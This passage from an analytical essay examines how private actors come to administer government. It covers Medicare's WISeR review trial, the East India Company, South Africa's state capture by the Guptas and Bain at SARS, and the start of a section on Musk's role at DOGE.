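The contractor may also be able to keep E low by withholding information. Aghion and Tirole consider an agent who has information that would make the principal's checking easier. He gains by sharing it only if he expects to keep more than a fraction e of his private benefit when the principal gets her way. If e is 0.9, he must expect to keep more than 90%. A rival lobbyist can often supply the facts that a lobbyist withholds, but a contractor may hold the only records.

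People working inside government also see information that no lobbyist would. By February 2025, DOGE had gained access to the system that handles virtually all federal payments, according to Morgenbesser's early and hostile account, *Why we should be worried about Elon Musk's siege of the US government*.

Judges may care less than economists about who is informed. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) considered a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a fund for telephone and internet services, mainly in rural and low-income communities. *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a Harvard Law Review comment on the case, notes that an association of telecoms carriers owns the company. Each quarter the company estimates the fund's costs and adds up the carriers' expected revenues, and the FCC uses those figures to set the rate that carriers must pay. The challengers complained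 that the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. The Court held that it was enough that the estimates could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

That is a test of formal authority. The Court had a decent reason not to count approvals, since the company might discuss its figures with the FCC before submitting them, or its task might be so narrow that there was little to dispute. Aghion and Tirole have a similar worry about counting how often a boss overrules subordinates, because subordinates won't make proposals they expect to fail. A more telling test would be whether anyone at the agency could redo the estimate and notice a mistake.

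### The choices inside a rule

Legislators can't foresee every case, so whoever applies a rule has to interpret it. Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a trial called WISeR in January 2026. In six states, private technology companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments before Medicare agrees to pay. There is a reasonable case for these reviews, since Medicare's spending per person on skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds, ranged from $143 in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*.

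The companies judge whether a particular patient's treatment meets Medicare's criteria, but they don't set the criteria. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has said that WISeR does not change what the programme covers. The companies do, however, have a financial interest in their decisions. When a doctor skips prior authorisation and a company later rejects the claim, CMS's *WISeR payment methodology* bases the company's payment on the amount Medicare would have paid, then applies a discount and a payment rate and adjusts the result for the company's accuracy and timeliness. A company that approved every such claim would earn nothing from these reviews.

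A lobbyist who wanted Medicare to spend less on skin substitutes would have to persuade CMS to narrow the coverage rules, and manufacturers and doctors could read the new rules and fight them. A private reviewer can cut spending by applying the existing rules slightly more strictly. That change is spread across thousands of files, and each patient sees only their own.

As safeguards, CMS said it would penalise companies for inappropriate denials and that patients and doctors could still appeal, according to *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, from Georgetown CHIR, a health insurance research centre. The digital rights group EFF sued to get internal status reports and doctors' complaints about the trial, and says they show widespread delays and denials of care. Complaints can't establish how many denials were wrong. To find that out, independent doctors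 would have to review a random sample of files, including those of patients who never appealed.

WISeR also illustrates the burden of action, although here the government acted first. Six House members introduced a bill in November 2025 to stop the trial, but the trial began two months later.

### When removal stops the service

An official can ignore a lobbyist without harming the public, but dismissing a company that pays pensions may stop the payments. The company therefore has leverage, the ability to obtain concessions by threatening to withhold, change or end something the other side needs, and it may never have to state the threat.

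In Aghion and Tirole's analysis of agents who act first and face review afterwards, a principal who can reverse a decision only at a cost will tolerate any loss smaller than that cost. A firm that is harder to replace can therefore impose larger losses before the government replaces it. If replacing a contractor would cost an agency $50 million, the agency will accept bad decisions that lose it $40 million, even though it would have refused them had the contractor asked first.

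*Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025) argues that the government's dependence on today's technology companies separates them from earlier corporate giants. The United Fruit Company built railways and ports across Central America and intervened in the region's politics, but Washington never needed it to run American government offices. Federal agencies now store records, communicate and analyse information on private systems. The paper describes a loop in which outsourcing makes the government dependent on a supplier, and the supplier uses the resulting political influence to win more outsourcing. If this is right, direct administration also makes a firm's lobbying more effective.

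They offer the loop as an interpretation and do not measure how often dependence turns into influence. Much also depends on what the private actor provides. When a temporary appointee leaves, the agency loses some knowledge but can still run its systems, whereas a supplier that owns the software can end the service by leaving. Governments become locked in to such suppliers largely through the contracts they write.

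### Drafted bills, private standards and borrowed staff

Some arrangements are hard to classify as either outside influence or direct administration. A lobbyist who drafts a bill chooses the wording and probably understands it better than the legislators who vote on it. If they haven't read it closely, E is low and the lobbyist has real authority over the details. But the legislators still have to approve the bill in public, and the old law stands until they do. They can also drop the lobbyist without interrupting any service. On balance this is outside influence, though the case would be closer if the legislature passed every bill lobbyists gave it.

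Private standards become direct administration when they bind people without an official's consent. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers' interests were often opposed to those of the firms they would be regulating. Congress then passed a new law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld it in 1940. The practical difference would depend on whether the agency knew enough about coal to challenge a proposed price.

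A small drafting choice can give a private association the power to change the law. Suppose a building law requires electricians to follow a wiring code that a private association writes. If the law names a particular edition, legislators have adopted a text they could have read before voting. If it requires "the current edition", the association changes what the law requires each time it publishes a new edition.

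Companies also lend employees to government offices or pay for fellows to work there. Späth and Molinero Junior list industry-funded fellows who draft legislation as one way technology companies shape policy. A fellow who writes memos for a senator influences decisions, while a borrowed engineer who can approve payments or switch off accounts carries them out, regardless of who pays the engineer's salary. The office can usually send either of them home easily. The larger concern is that both return to their employer knowing how the office works and what it plans to do next.

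### A continuum can still have two ends

These cases support the objection that lobbying and direct administration differ only in degree, and that "direct administration" is just a name for a great deal of influence. Späth and Molinero Junior observe that the line between public and private has always been blurry. Aghion and Tirole allow for many arrangements in which a contract or charter gives the agent some decisions and leaves the rest to the principal, and E can take any value between zero and one. A lobbyist whose friends control every veto point may have more power than a contractor watched by three auditors.

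Most of this is correct, and it is an argument against any law that depends entirely on a single label. Wherever legislators draw the line, some firms will structure their role to avoid crossing it, for instance by "recommending" decisions that nobody at the agency can question.

Even if lobbying and direct administration lie on a continuum, they need different safeguards. Spending disclosures and rival lobbyists partly restrain a lobbyist, but they do almost nothing to restrain a claims reviewer who has never met a legislator. Restraining the reviewer requires an appeals process, logs that outsiders can inspect, and a public employee who can tell when a denial is wrong. These safeguards wouldn't make sense for a lobbyist, who has no claimants and makes no official decisions.

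Separating the five differences also makes the continuum easier to handle. A government can assess how much discretion a firm has and provide appeals to match, and it can estimate how long replacing the firm would take and decide whether to pay for a second supplier. It can do both without first settling whether the firm has become part of the state.

### One actor or a whole industry

Firms in an industry have to agree on what to ask government for. If five firms each have an independent 80% chance of backing a plan, all five will back it only 33% of the time. They may settle for something none of them opposes, such as a lower tax. A firm or person acting alone doesn't need partners to agree and can pursue a plan that would ruin rivals.

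Moe and Howell's contrast between a president and Congress applies here too. A private administrator with one owner can move quickly and without notice, as a president can, while an industry association, like Congress, has trouble getting its members to act together.

Rivals inside a coalition also watch one another. If one member secretly bends a rule in its own favour, another has a reason to tell the regulator or a journalist. When a firm acts alone, its employees might speak up, but no competitor is involved who could do the same.

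A single private actor is easier to remove than an industry. A government can cancel one contract or end one appointment, but voters can't dismiss an industry, which also survives the failure of any one member. Morgenbesser argued that Musk's role at DOGE was not a coup because Musk was working with President Trump, not trying to unseat him. Trump could have ended that role at any time, so this check on Musk depended on whether Trump wanted to use it.

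Accountability is also easier when the people responsible can be identified. Ismail contrasts South Africa and South Korea, where evidence identifies the families and companies involved in capture, with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the people responsible are much harder to name. But Ismail also finds that when an economic crisis forces captured leaders out, the conditions that allowed the capture seldom change. A government that replaces a private administrator may likewise keep the same broad delegation and shortage of experts.

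## Government by chartered company: the East India Company

Britain took 85 years to replace the East India Company, a private company that governed much of India. English monarchs had openly granted the company its first public powers through royal charters, and they had a practical reason to do so. Ilbert's *The Government of India* (1922), a legal history, explains that international law and diplomacy barely reached beyond Europe in the seventeenth century. Merchants trading with Asia therefore needed an organisation strong enough to negotiate with local rulers, discipline its own employees and fight off European rivals.

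### From by-laws to an army

Elizabeth I granted the Company's first charter on 31 December 1600. It gave a group of London merchants a 15-year monopoly on trade with the lands between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan, according to Lancaster University's *East India Company*. The Company could also make rules for its employees and punish those who broke them, much as a town corporation could. Accounts differ on whether it could make war. The historian William Dalrymple says in *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* (2026) that it could from the start. The notes to an online edition of the *Charter of the East India Company* say that the Company's Dutch rival had explicit powers of war and diplomacy, which put the English company at a disadvantage.

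Later charters gave the Company explicit powers of government. In 1661 Charles II let it judge everyone living under it in civil and criminal cases, send out warships, and make war or peace with any non-Christian people. He gave it Bombay in 1669 for a rent of £10 a year, and the right to mint coins there in 1677. A 1683 charter let it raise troops and impose martial law, though the Crown kept the right to make war or peace itself.

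The Company paid for these privileges, at first with gifts and bribes and later with loans. In 1698 it offered the state £700,000 for a monopoly secured by law, but a rival group offered to lend £2 million at 8% interest and won a charter of its own. The old Company bought a large stake in the new one, and by 1709 the two had merged. The merged Company won an extension in 1730 by lending £200,000 without interest. It won another in 1744 by lending more than £1 million at 3%, and by then the state was in debt to a company it was responsible for overseeing.

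### Did a trading firm drift into government?

Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) and earlier work that the East India Company was a government long before it conquered Bengal. Historians had long described it as a trading firm that became a ruler by accident. Ilbert calls the years 1600 to 1765 "the trading period".

Much of Stern's evidence comes from the 1680s, when the Company went to court against Thomas Sandys, who was trading with Asia without its licence. In his account, the Company pursued such traders because they defied its authority as a government as well as its monopoly. It argued in court that it, not the Crown, maintained the forts, troops and diplomacy that made trade with Asia possible. Sandys's lawyers replied that such powers turned the Company into "a sort of republic for the management of trade", but the Company won. In 1689 its directors resolved that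 they cared as much about raising revenue as about trade, because revenue "must make us a nation in India".

This is hard to reconcile with the idea of an accident, but it is better evidence of what the directors wanted than of what they could do. They still needed the Mughal emperor's permission to operate, and his empire covered most of the subcontinent. The break-up of that empire and Britain's wars with France gave them the opportunity for conquest, and they had planned neither. Stern argues persuasively that the Company governed from early on, but the older view still helps explain why it came to govern so many people.

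After the conquest of Bengal, the Company's directors increasingly claimed their powers as their own rights, whereas they had earlier treated them as privileges the Crown had delegated. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) traces this change through the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. When the directors petitioned Parliament in 1698, they defended the Company's "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but in 1772 they mentioned only rights.

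### Taxing Bengal

In June 1757 Robert Clive, commanding the Company's troops, defeated the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal at Plassey. The Company won again at Buxar in 1764, and in August 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Clive later told Parliament that this territory held 20 million people and yielded £5 million to £6 million a year. The Company took the revenue and controlled the army. A puppet nawab remained responsible for criminal justice, although he no longer had the money or soldiers to enforce it.

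Tax revenue now financed trade. European merchants had long shipped silver to Asia to pay for goods, but the Company could buy cloth in Bengal with taxes collected there and sell it in London. Taxes also paid for soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. The Company's Indian army began in 1748 with a small force at Madras. By about 1770 it had 30,000 men, according to Ilbert, or 50,000 by Clive's count. By 1803 it had about 200,000, roughly twice the size of the British army, according to Dalrymple.

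The Company's officers had personal financial reasons to want power. In the early eighteenth century a junior clerk with five years' service earned £10 a year, and a member of a governing council earned £80. They made most of their money by trading on their own account and taking bribes, and those with troops behind them could demand better terms. A parliamentary committee found that, excluding what Clive received after Plassey, Bengal's princes and other inhabitants had given Company men £5.9 million between 1757 and 1766, about as much as a year's revenue from the whole territory. Clive later tried to stop the abuses by giving senior staff a share of the profits from the salt monopoly, worth about £7,000 a year to a colonel.

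Shareholders wanted a share too, and over the directors' opposition they raised the dividend from 6% to 10% in 1766 and to 12.5% in 1767. The Company couldn't afford this because wars were expensive, payments to Indian rulers took about £1 million a year, and debts had passed £6 million.

Drought and crop failure led to the Bengal famine of 1770. Ilbert says it killed more than a third of the population, while Dalrymple puts the toll at perhaps a fifth and partly blames the Company's negligence. The Company made some attempt to stop grain exports and hoarding. But the people who controlled Bengal's revenue answered to shareholders in London, and the directors went on declaring dividends of at least 12% after the famine. In July 1772 they admitted that the Company was £1.3 million short of what it had to pay over the next three months.

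### How Parliament took control

When the Company asked for a financial rescue, Parliament got its first real chance to change how India was governed. In 1773 it lent the Company £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act alongside the loan. It then took away the Company's powers piece by piece.

| Year | What Parliament took or imposed | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | A governor-general and council named in the Act, a court of Crown judges in Calcutta, a ban on accepting presents | Bengal's revenue, the trade monopoly, the right to make later appointments |
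| 1784 | A Board of Control, appointed by the king, that could rewrite the directors' orders to India | Most appointments and daily administration |
| 1813 | An end to the monopoly on most trade with India, a statement that the Crown was sovereign | The tea and China trades, 20 more years of government |
| 1833 | An end to all the Company's trading | 20 more years of government in trust for the Crown, a £630,000 yearly dividend from Indian revenue |
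| 1853 | A third of the directors' seats, control over appointments | Government until Parliament decided otherwise |
| 1858 | The territory, the government and the army | A shell that closed in 1874 |

The early Acts worked badly. The 1773 Act let a majority of the council overrule the governor-general, Warren Hastings, and left the new court's powers unclear. The prime minister, Lord North, also avoided settling who owned Bengal. Ilbert explains that Company officials could therefore say they were acting for the Mughal emperor when British law made an action hard to justify.

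The 1784 Act described conquest as "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". It barred the governor-general from starting most wars without the directors' permission. Yet between 1798 and 1805 another governor-general, Lord Wellesley, annexed so much territory that the Company was again in financial trouble. A letter to India and its reply took ten months, long enough for an official to fight a war and negotiate the peace, so officials in India often made the decisions about war that were formally London's to make.

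Parliament also tried to hold one of those officials, Hastings, personally responsible. In 1782 the House of Commons demanded that the Company recall him, but the shareholders kept him in office. He came home in 1785, and his impeachment trial began in 1788. Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution, called the Company "a state in the disguise of a merchant". Hastings maintained that his powers over the territory of Benares came from Mughal law, not from an Act of Parliament. The House of Lords acquitted him in 1795. Srivastava credits the trial with helping to establish that the Company answered to Parliament. The trial surely publicised the abuses, but its separate effect is hard to judge because the Board of Control already existed.

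### Why it took so long

According to Dalrymple, about 40% of members of Parliament held shares in the Company, and more than a fifth of its directors sat in Parliament at some point. Governing India gave the Company more money to spend on influence in Britain, which made it harder to remove from India.

The state needed that money too. From 1767 the Company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year in return for keeping its Indian territory and revenues. By the end of the century its yearly spending in Britain equalled about a quarter of the government's. Ministers could not easily let such a company fail. In 1773 Parliament let it ship its unsold tea directly to America, undercutting colonial merchants, and protesters threw the tea into Boston harbour. Parliament had put the Company's solvency ahead of peace with its own colonists. Dalrymple blames this law for Britain's loss of 13 colonies,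 though that overstates the effect of one law.

Some opponents of reform had a better argument, that taking power from a private administrator can make a minister dangerously strong. In 1783 the minister Charles James Fox proposed giving seven commissioners, named by Parliament, the power to hire and dismiss everyone in the Company's service. His critics, who weren't necessarily defending the Company, said he wanted India's jobs for his own party. The king helped to defeat the bill in the House of Lords, and Pitt's Act of 1784 avoided the problem by leaving most appointments with the Company.

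Expiry dates did more than any trial to help Parliament control the company. Opponents usually have to undo what a private administrator has done, but when a charter expires, the company needs a new law to carry on. Major changes came when the charter ran out in 1813 and 1833, and Ilbert finds little important legislation on India in the 20 years after either date. But expiry only gave Parliament an opportunity, which it wasted in 1793, when it was preoccupied with war with France. By 1813, however, British merchants were lobbying hard for access to Asia because Napoleon had closed European ports to them.

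The Indian uprising of 1857, in which hundreds of thousands of people died, finally ended Company rule, and the Crown took over the following year. Dalrymple notes that the economic exploitation of India continued much as before.

### Stanger's comparison with technology firms

In *Efficiency − or empire?* (2025), the political scientist Allison Stanger compares the Company's rise with Elon Musk's role at DOGE, an idea she develops in *The AI Raj* (2025). In her account, a private actor takes on a limited task, uses its success to justify more power, and ends up governing. She argues that data and software have replaced trading posts and private armies as the means of doing this, and that a process that once took centuries now takes months. Within weeks of DOGE gaining access to federal payment systems, there were reports that its staff could alter government records. The Berkman Klein Center's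 *AI Raj* (2025) quotes her warning of "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns".

Her best point is that a decision can take effect before anyone with the power to reverse it understands it. Directors in London read about wars months after they had started. A congressional inquiry can also take months, while an engineer can change a payment system overnight.

She is less convincing when she says the Company's transformation was so gradual that few contemporaries noticed. Sandys's lawyers noticed it in the 1680s, and in 1772 William Bolts ridiculed the idea of giving "a body of mere traders" unlimited sovereign authority. If Stern is right, the directors had been writing down their ambitions for decades. Parliament had warnings but little reason to act on them while the money was coming in, so earlier warnings about technology firms may not be enough either.

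Technology firms also lack the Company's territory and army, as Dalrymple concedes while making a similar comparison. The Company could tax people who had never bought anything from it and send soldiers if they refused. A software supplier can rely only on its contracts and on how badly its customers need it. This difference matters more for the people such a firm might govern than for the firm's power over its own government, because the Company never used its army against Britain. At home it relied on shareholders in Parliament, loans and the difficulty of replacing it, and a modern supplier can have similar advantages.

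Distance from London protected the Company, but a firm whose offices and executives are within reach of the police lacks that protection. In 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a huge financial technology firm, two days before trading was due to begin. No minister in London could have stopped anything in Calcutta that quickly. A democracy would probably take longer than China did, because few institutions can block the Chinese government's decisions.

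The East India Company made Britain far richer and more powerful, so strengthening a government does not distinguish technology firms from it. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* objects to calling those firms sovereign states because they strengthen governments as well as undermine them.

The comparison between the Company and modern firms is weakest for people who can vote. Indians had no vote for the Parliament that oversaw the Company, and they gained none when the Crown replaced it. Americans can vote out a government that hands public functions to a private firm. Foreigners who depend on such a firm, such as a Ukrainian soldier who needs SpaceX's Starlink to communicate, have no vote in American elections and no say in how the firm is managed. In that respect, they are closer to the Company's subjects than American users are.

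## Private control through chosen officials: South Africa

The Gupta brothers, Ajay, Atul and Rajesh, had the support of Jacob Zuma, who as president of South Africa from 2009 to 2018 could appoint and dismiss the ministers in charge of the treasury, the police and the state-owned companies. The brothers held no public office in the country and had no charter, unlike the East India Company, which governed under its own name and had charters that set out what it could do.

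Control through chosen officials is on the boundary between outside influence and direct administration. Like a lobbyist, the private actor still needs an official to sign each decision. But if an official refuses, a family with the president's backing can ask for a different official, while a lobbyist has to keep persuading. The family is also hard to remove because its members hold no post from which they could be dismissed. The arrangement is vulnerable because every instruction passes through someone who could refuse it and later testify.

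Many did testify to the State Capture Commission (2022), usually called the Zondo Commission after its chairman, Judge Raymond Zondo. It heard more than 300 witnesses and published its report in parts during the first half of 2022. Its findings are not verdicts. In his *Final Report* (2018) on an earlier inquiry into the tax authority, the retired judge Robert Nugent explains that a commission looks for information and reports to the president, whereas a court rules on what others bring to it.

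### How the Guptas used the president's power

Themba Maseko, who ran the government's communications service, testified that Ajay Gupta told him in 2010 to steer state advertising to the family's newspaper, The New Age. Maseko refused, and a few months later Zuma's government moved him out of the job.

Mcebisi Jonas testified that in October 2015, when he was deputy finance minister, one of the Gupta brothers offered to make him finance minister and pay him R600 million if he helped the family's businesses and removed senior Treasury officials. Jonas refused. The Guptas denied making the offer, but the commission accepted his account.

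Less than seven weeks later, Zuma dismissed the finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, and appointed Des van Rooyen, a little-known member of parliament. The currency fell so sharply that Zuma replaced van Rooyen after four days with Pravin Gordhan, who had held the post before. Investors had forced Zuma to reverse an appointment that no law prevented, but they don't react this way to posts they don't watch, such as a directorship at a state railway.

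State-owned companies therefore drew less attention, and they had large budgets. In 2010 Zuma replaced the minister responsible for them, Barbara Hogan, with Malusi Gigaba, who changed their boards. Brian Molefe became chief executive of Transnet, the freight railway company, in 2011 and moved to Eskom, the electricity company, in 2015. The Zondo Commission noted that The New Age had predicted Molefe's appointment at Transnet before the company advertised the job. In 2014 a Gupta associate was already talking about the Eskom job.

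Large contracts followed at the state companies Transnet and Eskom. The cost of 1,064 locomotives for Transnet rose from an estimated R38.6 billion to R54.5 billion. The commission found that a Chinese manufacturer had agreed to pay about a fifth of the value of its contracts to companies in the Guptas' circle. In April 2016 Eskom paid a Gupta company about R659 million in advance for coal, and the commission found that the payment helped the company buy a mine.

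The commission estimated that the state spent about R57 billion, or roughly $3.5 billion at the time of the report, on contracts tainted by state capture, nearly all of it through Transnet and Eskom. At least R15 billion of this went to the Guptas' network. The R57 billion is the value of the contracts, not the loss, since Transnet received some locomotives.

The Mail & Guardian reports the commission's finding that a South African Airways official and the consultancy Regiments rigged a R12.5 million airline tender, which a consortium of Regiments and McKinsey won in 2013.

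### Bain at the tax authority

Bain & Company, an American management consultancy, reached the South African Revenue Service (SARS) through the same president, and the commissions documented in unusual detail how it did so. SARS was not obviously failing. Nugent cites a 2014 International Monetary Fund review in which SARS met good international practice on 15 of 27 indicators and fell one step short on 11 more.

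In 2013 Bain's South African office signed an agreement with a small company owned by a television producer and another artist. The agreement listed the South African Revenue Service (SARS) among its first targets. The company had no website or trading history, but Bain paid it R3.6 million a year, making it the second best paid of the firm's 53 advisers worldwide. Senior people at Bain asked how the arrangement would look if the public learned of it. Athol Williams, who oversaw Bain's internal investigation before resigning and becoming a whistleblower, told the Zondo Commission that the two men were really offering access to politicians.

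Vittorio Massone, who ran Bain's South African office, met Zuma about 17 times between August 2012 and July 2014. He also met Tom Moyane, whom Zuma wanted to put in charge of SARS. In April 2014 Massone told a colleague by email that SARS was a "go" after the coming election. In June his team showed Moyane a plan for his first 100 days, with a slide about finding "individuals to neutralize". Zuma gave Moyane the job that September, after more than 120 people had applied. Nugent infers from the emails that Zuma had already assured Bain of the appointment and a contract.

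A Bain executive then drafted the document inviting firms to bid. SARS hired Bain in January 2015 for six weeks, at R2.6 million, and a SARS committee insisted on an open tender for any further work. Bain and SARS avoided that tender by using exceptions for emergencies and sole suppliers, and the job grew to 27 months and about R164 million. In 2016 Bain argued that the money already spent would be wasted unless it carried out a third phase. The Treasury relented, although Williams testified that the third phase was about something different. The unfinished work gave Bain leverage even though it did not control any system that SARS depended on.

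Moyane lost or drove out the people best able to question the plan. The chief operating officer, whom the plan had proposed "testing", left within weeks, and five more senior officials had gone by the end of May 2015. A senior SARS employee testified that executives first saw Bain's new structure that August, after it had been decided, but Moyane said he had always consulted his team. The restructuring displaced about 200 managers, according to Nugent, and Daily Maverick (2022) puts the total loss at more than 2,000 skilled staff. In Aghion and Tirole's model of authority, departures like these make an agency less likely to know enough to overrule its contractor. Fewer people were left to correct Bain's partners, who had almost no experience of tax authorities.

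SARS also lost much of its ability to investigate. When Moyane dismantled its enforcement division, the division had at least 87 projects under way, many of them on tobacco and alcohol smuggling. Johann van Loggerenberg, who had run the division, testified that tobacco duties rose from R10.8 billion to R13.1 billion while its tobacco project was active. Duties later fell by 15%, and the illegal share of the trade grew to 30%. Van Loggerenberg was not a neutral witness, since he was among those forced out, but the timing of the fall supports his account.

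The damage to total revenue is harder to measure. BusinessLIVE's *Sars commissioner should be apolitical, says Nugent* (2018) describes a R100 billion shortfall in tax collection that had developed since 2014. A weak economy probably explains part of it. Moyane's side pointed out that he was the first commissioner to collect R1 trillion in a year. Gordhan replied that growth and inflation would have brought SARS to that figure under any commissioner.

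### Turning investigators on the investigators

The Sunday Times published more than 30 articles between 2014 and 2016 with allegations about a "rogue unit" at SARS that had supposedly spied on Zuma. The paper later withdrew the story and apologised, and in 2020 the High Court found no basis for calling the unit unlawful. By then, Moyane had used the story to suspend his whole executive committee, and he never asked the accused for their side.

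The police and prosecutors targeted Gordhan, who had led SARS before becoming finance minister. In October 2016 prosecutors charged him with fraud for approving a colleague's early retirement. A SARS lawyer had advised Moyane two years earlier that the arrangement was lawful. The police also planned to question Vlok Symington, the official who had given the original legal advice. Before they came, his manager gave him their questions in a bundle of papers from Moyane's office, which also contained some emails. Symington testified that Moyane's bodyguard and members of the Hawks, the police unit for serious crime, kept him in a boardroom while they tried to get the papers back. He recorded this on his phone. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gordhan within weeks.

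This episode shows how far control of appointments can extend private power. Neither Bain nor the Guptas could charge anyone with a crime, but an official with the right connections could start the process, and a minister who stood in the way then had to spend his time defending himself.

### What the commissions found, and Bain's reply

Nugent called the events at SARS a "premeditated offensive" planned by Bain's local office so that Moyane could seize control and Bain could make money. He found no evidence that Bain's parent firm in Boston was complicit but held it responsible for work done under its name. He also concluded that Massone had repeatedly committed perjury. The Zondo Commission found that Zuma and Moyane had played critical roles in deliberately capturing SARS. It called this one of the few cases where the evidence showed Zuma personally involved in planning a takeover. It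 recommended that prosecutors consider charges over Bain's contracts and charge Moyane with perjury for giving false evidence to Parliament. Moyane denied any part in state capture.

In December 2018 Bain & Company called its involvement "a serious failure" and admitted significant errors of judgement, but said it had not intended the damage. It repaid R217 million, including interest, according to SowetanLIVE's *Bain pays back the money over botched Sars work* (2018). Nugent replied that full disclosure would help the public more than repayment, which on its own could be taken for marketing. According to Moonstone's *How Zuma and Moyane exerted a 'Bainful' influence on Sars*, Bain said after the Zondo report that it was "deeply sorry" but had no motive, "monetary or otherwise", to damage SARS.

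Bain may be right about its motive, since a consultancy can profit from reorganising a tax authority without wanting it to collect less tax. But that answers only part of the charge, because Nugent found that Massone and his local partners knew what was going on, even if they did not at first expect it to be so brutal. After Moyane forced out the chief operating officer, one of them wrote that he was now scared of Moyane, yet the firm kept working at SARS for more than two more years.

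### Three ways to capture a state

*State capture and development* (Dávid-Barrett, 2023) sorts captors' methods into three groups. Captors shape the rules through constitutions, laws and control of elections. They steer administration through budgets, appointments and contracts. They also disable the institutions that could hold them to account, such as courts, auditors, tax authorities and the press. Captors don't need every method, and tend to choose the ones local institutions resist least.

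| | The Guptas | SARS |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping rules | The alleged offer to Jonas, which would have given them a finance minister | Bain's proposal to Zuma for one agency to handle all government purchasing |
| Steering administration | Ministers, boards and executives; contracts at Transnet and Eskom | Moyane's appointment, the restructuring, Bain's own contract |
| Disabling checks | Friendly coverage from the family's own newspaper and television channel | The closed investigations, the "rogue unit" story, the charges against Gordhan |

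South Africa fits the first group least well. Zuma left the country's constitution in place, including the courts and the offices that later exposed him, whereas Viktor Orbán rewrote Hungary's after winning a two-thirds majority. Dávid-Barrett does list the Guptas' contracts with state companies under rule-shaping, arguing that whoever controls a country's railways or electricity can set terms for the rest of the economy. But the contracts fit at least as well under administration, since the family mainly used the companies as a source of money.

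She also explains that such control can be hard to prove because a well-chosen appointee works out what the patron wants without being told. People appointed only in an "acting" capacity are even more eager to please, because they have yet to earn the permanent job. An investigator may therefore read every email and find nothing improper. Bain's emails are valuable evidence partly because its partners wrote down things that more careful people would not have.

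In Dávid-Barrett's account, President Zuma helped the Guptas partly because earlier corruption scandals had left him needing protection from prosecution. Both sides gained, and it is hard to say which was using the other. If only the Guptas had been removed, Zuma would still have feared prosecution and had the power to appoint officials, and he could have found another partner.

### What ended it

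In 2016, Jonas and other officials who had refused the Guptas began to speak publicly. That November the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, whose office investigates misconduct in government, published the first rigorous account of the family's influence. She instructed Zuma to set up a judicial inquiry but to let the chief justice choose the judge, so that Zuma would not choose his own investigator. He challenged this in court and lost in December 2017. Meanwhile, the press, which had earlier helped to destroy SARS's management, helped to expose the people who gained from it. Journalists obtained a huge collection of emails from the Guptas' businesses and published stories from them throughout the second half of 2017.

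None of this removed Zuma from office. In August 2017 he survived a secret no-confidence vote in parliament by 198 votes to 177, although his party, the African National Congress (ANC), knew about the press reports. The Zondo Commission harshly criticized the ANC for failing to stop the decline of one state institution after another. But in December 2017 the party elected Cyril Ramaphosa as its leader over a candidate whom Zuma supported, by a margin of 179 votes out of about 4,700. Two months later the party forced Zuma to resign. Ramaphosa suspended Moyane in March 2018 and dismissed him in November.

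Control through one officeholder can therefore end quickly. Once Zuma had gone, the Guptas had no contract or software with which to make his successor cooperate. Yet the narrow vote suggests their control might easily have lasted. The courts and the Public Protector had made the evidence hard to ignore, but whether anyone in power would act on it depended on the votes of fewer than a hundred delegates.

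### Recovery by 2026

In November 2026, the government said it had recovered R17.2 billion linked to state capture, according to *Government recovers R17.2 billion linked to state capture* (2026) from SAnews, the state's own news service. That equals about 30% of the R57 billion in tainted contracts, though the two figures may not cover the same contracts. Six cases had ended, all in convictions, and 15 more were before the courts.

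The people at the centre of state capture have mostly avoided trial for it. Courts in the United Arab Emirates refused in 2023 to extradite Atul and Rajesh Gupta. Zuma went to prison in 2021, but for defying an order to testify before the commission. In October 2026 Gupta associates were back in court over a R24.9 million contract for a study. Investigators say the company Nulane passed the work on to Deloitte for R1.5 million. Patel's *Nulane corruption case revived* (2026) reports that an appeal ruling had allowed prosecutors to bring the case again. The accused have not been convicted.

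That same month, prosecutors also had to provisionally withdraw a R191 million corruption case against Khomotso Phahlane, whom Zuma had made acting police chief in 2015. Njilo's *R191m corruption case against ex-police chief Phahlane is withdrawn* (2026) adds that they were reviewing more than 40 other high-profile matters. After ten years, witnesses forget and documents disappear, so a captor who weakens investigators can keep benefiting long after losing power.

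SARS recovered faster than the courts. Its acting commissioner had begun repairing it before Nugent finished his inquiry, and in 2019 it reopened a dedicated centre for large businesses. In 2022 the Treasury barred Bain from government contracts for ten years. Wider reform has been slower. The government counts 34 of its 60 promised actions as complete or substantially complete, but Mafisa's *'It is disappointing'* (2026) reports that Zondo disputes official assurances that his recommendations are being carried out in full.

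The largest gap is in public purchasing, which the captors relied on most. The commission wanted an independent agency to fight corruption there, and Grange's *No procurement watchdog body yet, four years past State Capture report* (2026) found that the agency still did not exist in August 2026. The Constitutional Court has since struck down the 2024 law meant to reform the system, so parliament will have to pass another. The commission traced many of the system's weaknesses to at least 2002, seven years before Zuma became president.

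## An individual inside the executive: Elon Musk and DOGE

Unlike the Guptas, who needed officials to act for them, Elon Musk joined the American government himself. In January 2025 he started work at the White House as a special government employee, a category for temporary officials who may serve up to 130 days in any 365-day period. He continued to run Tesla, SpaceX and his other companies.

Musk took the third route, appointment, but without most of the conditions that usually come with a powerful post. Unlike a cabinet secretary, he was never confirmed by the Senate and had no powers set out in statute. He also kept his companies under lighter ethics rules, while a secretary usually has to sell shares that conflict with the job.

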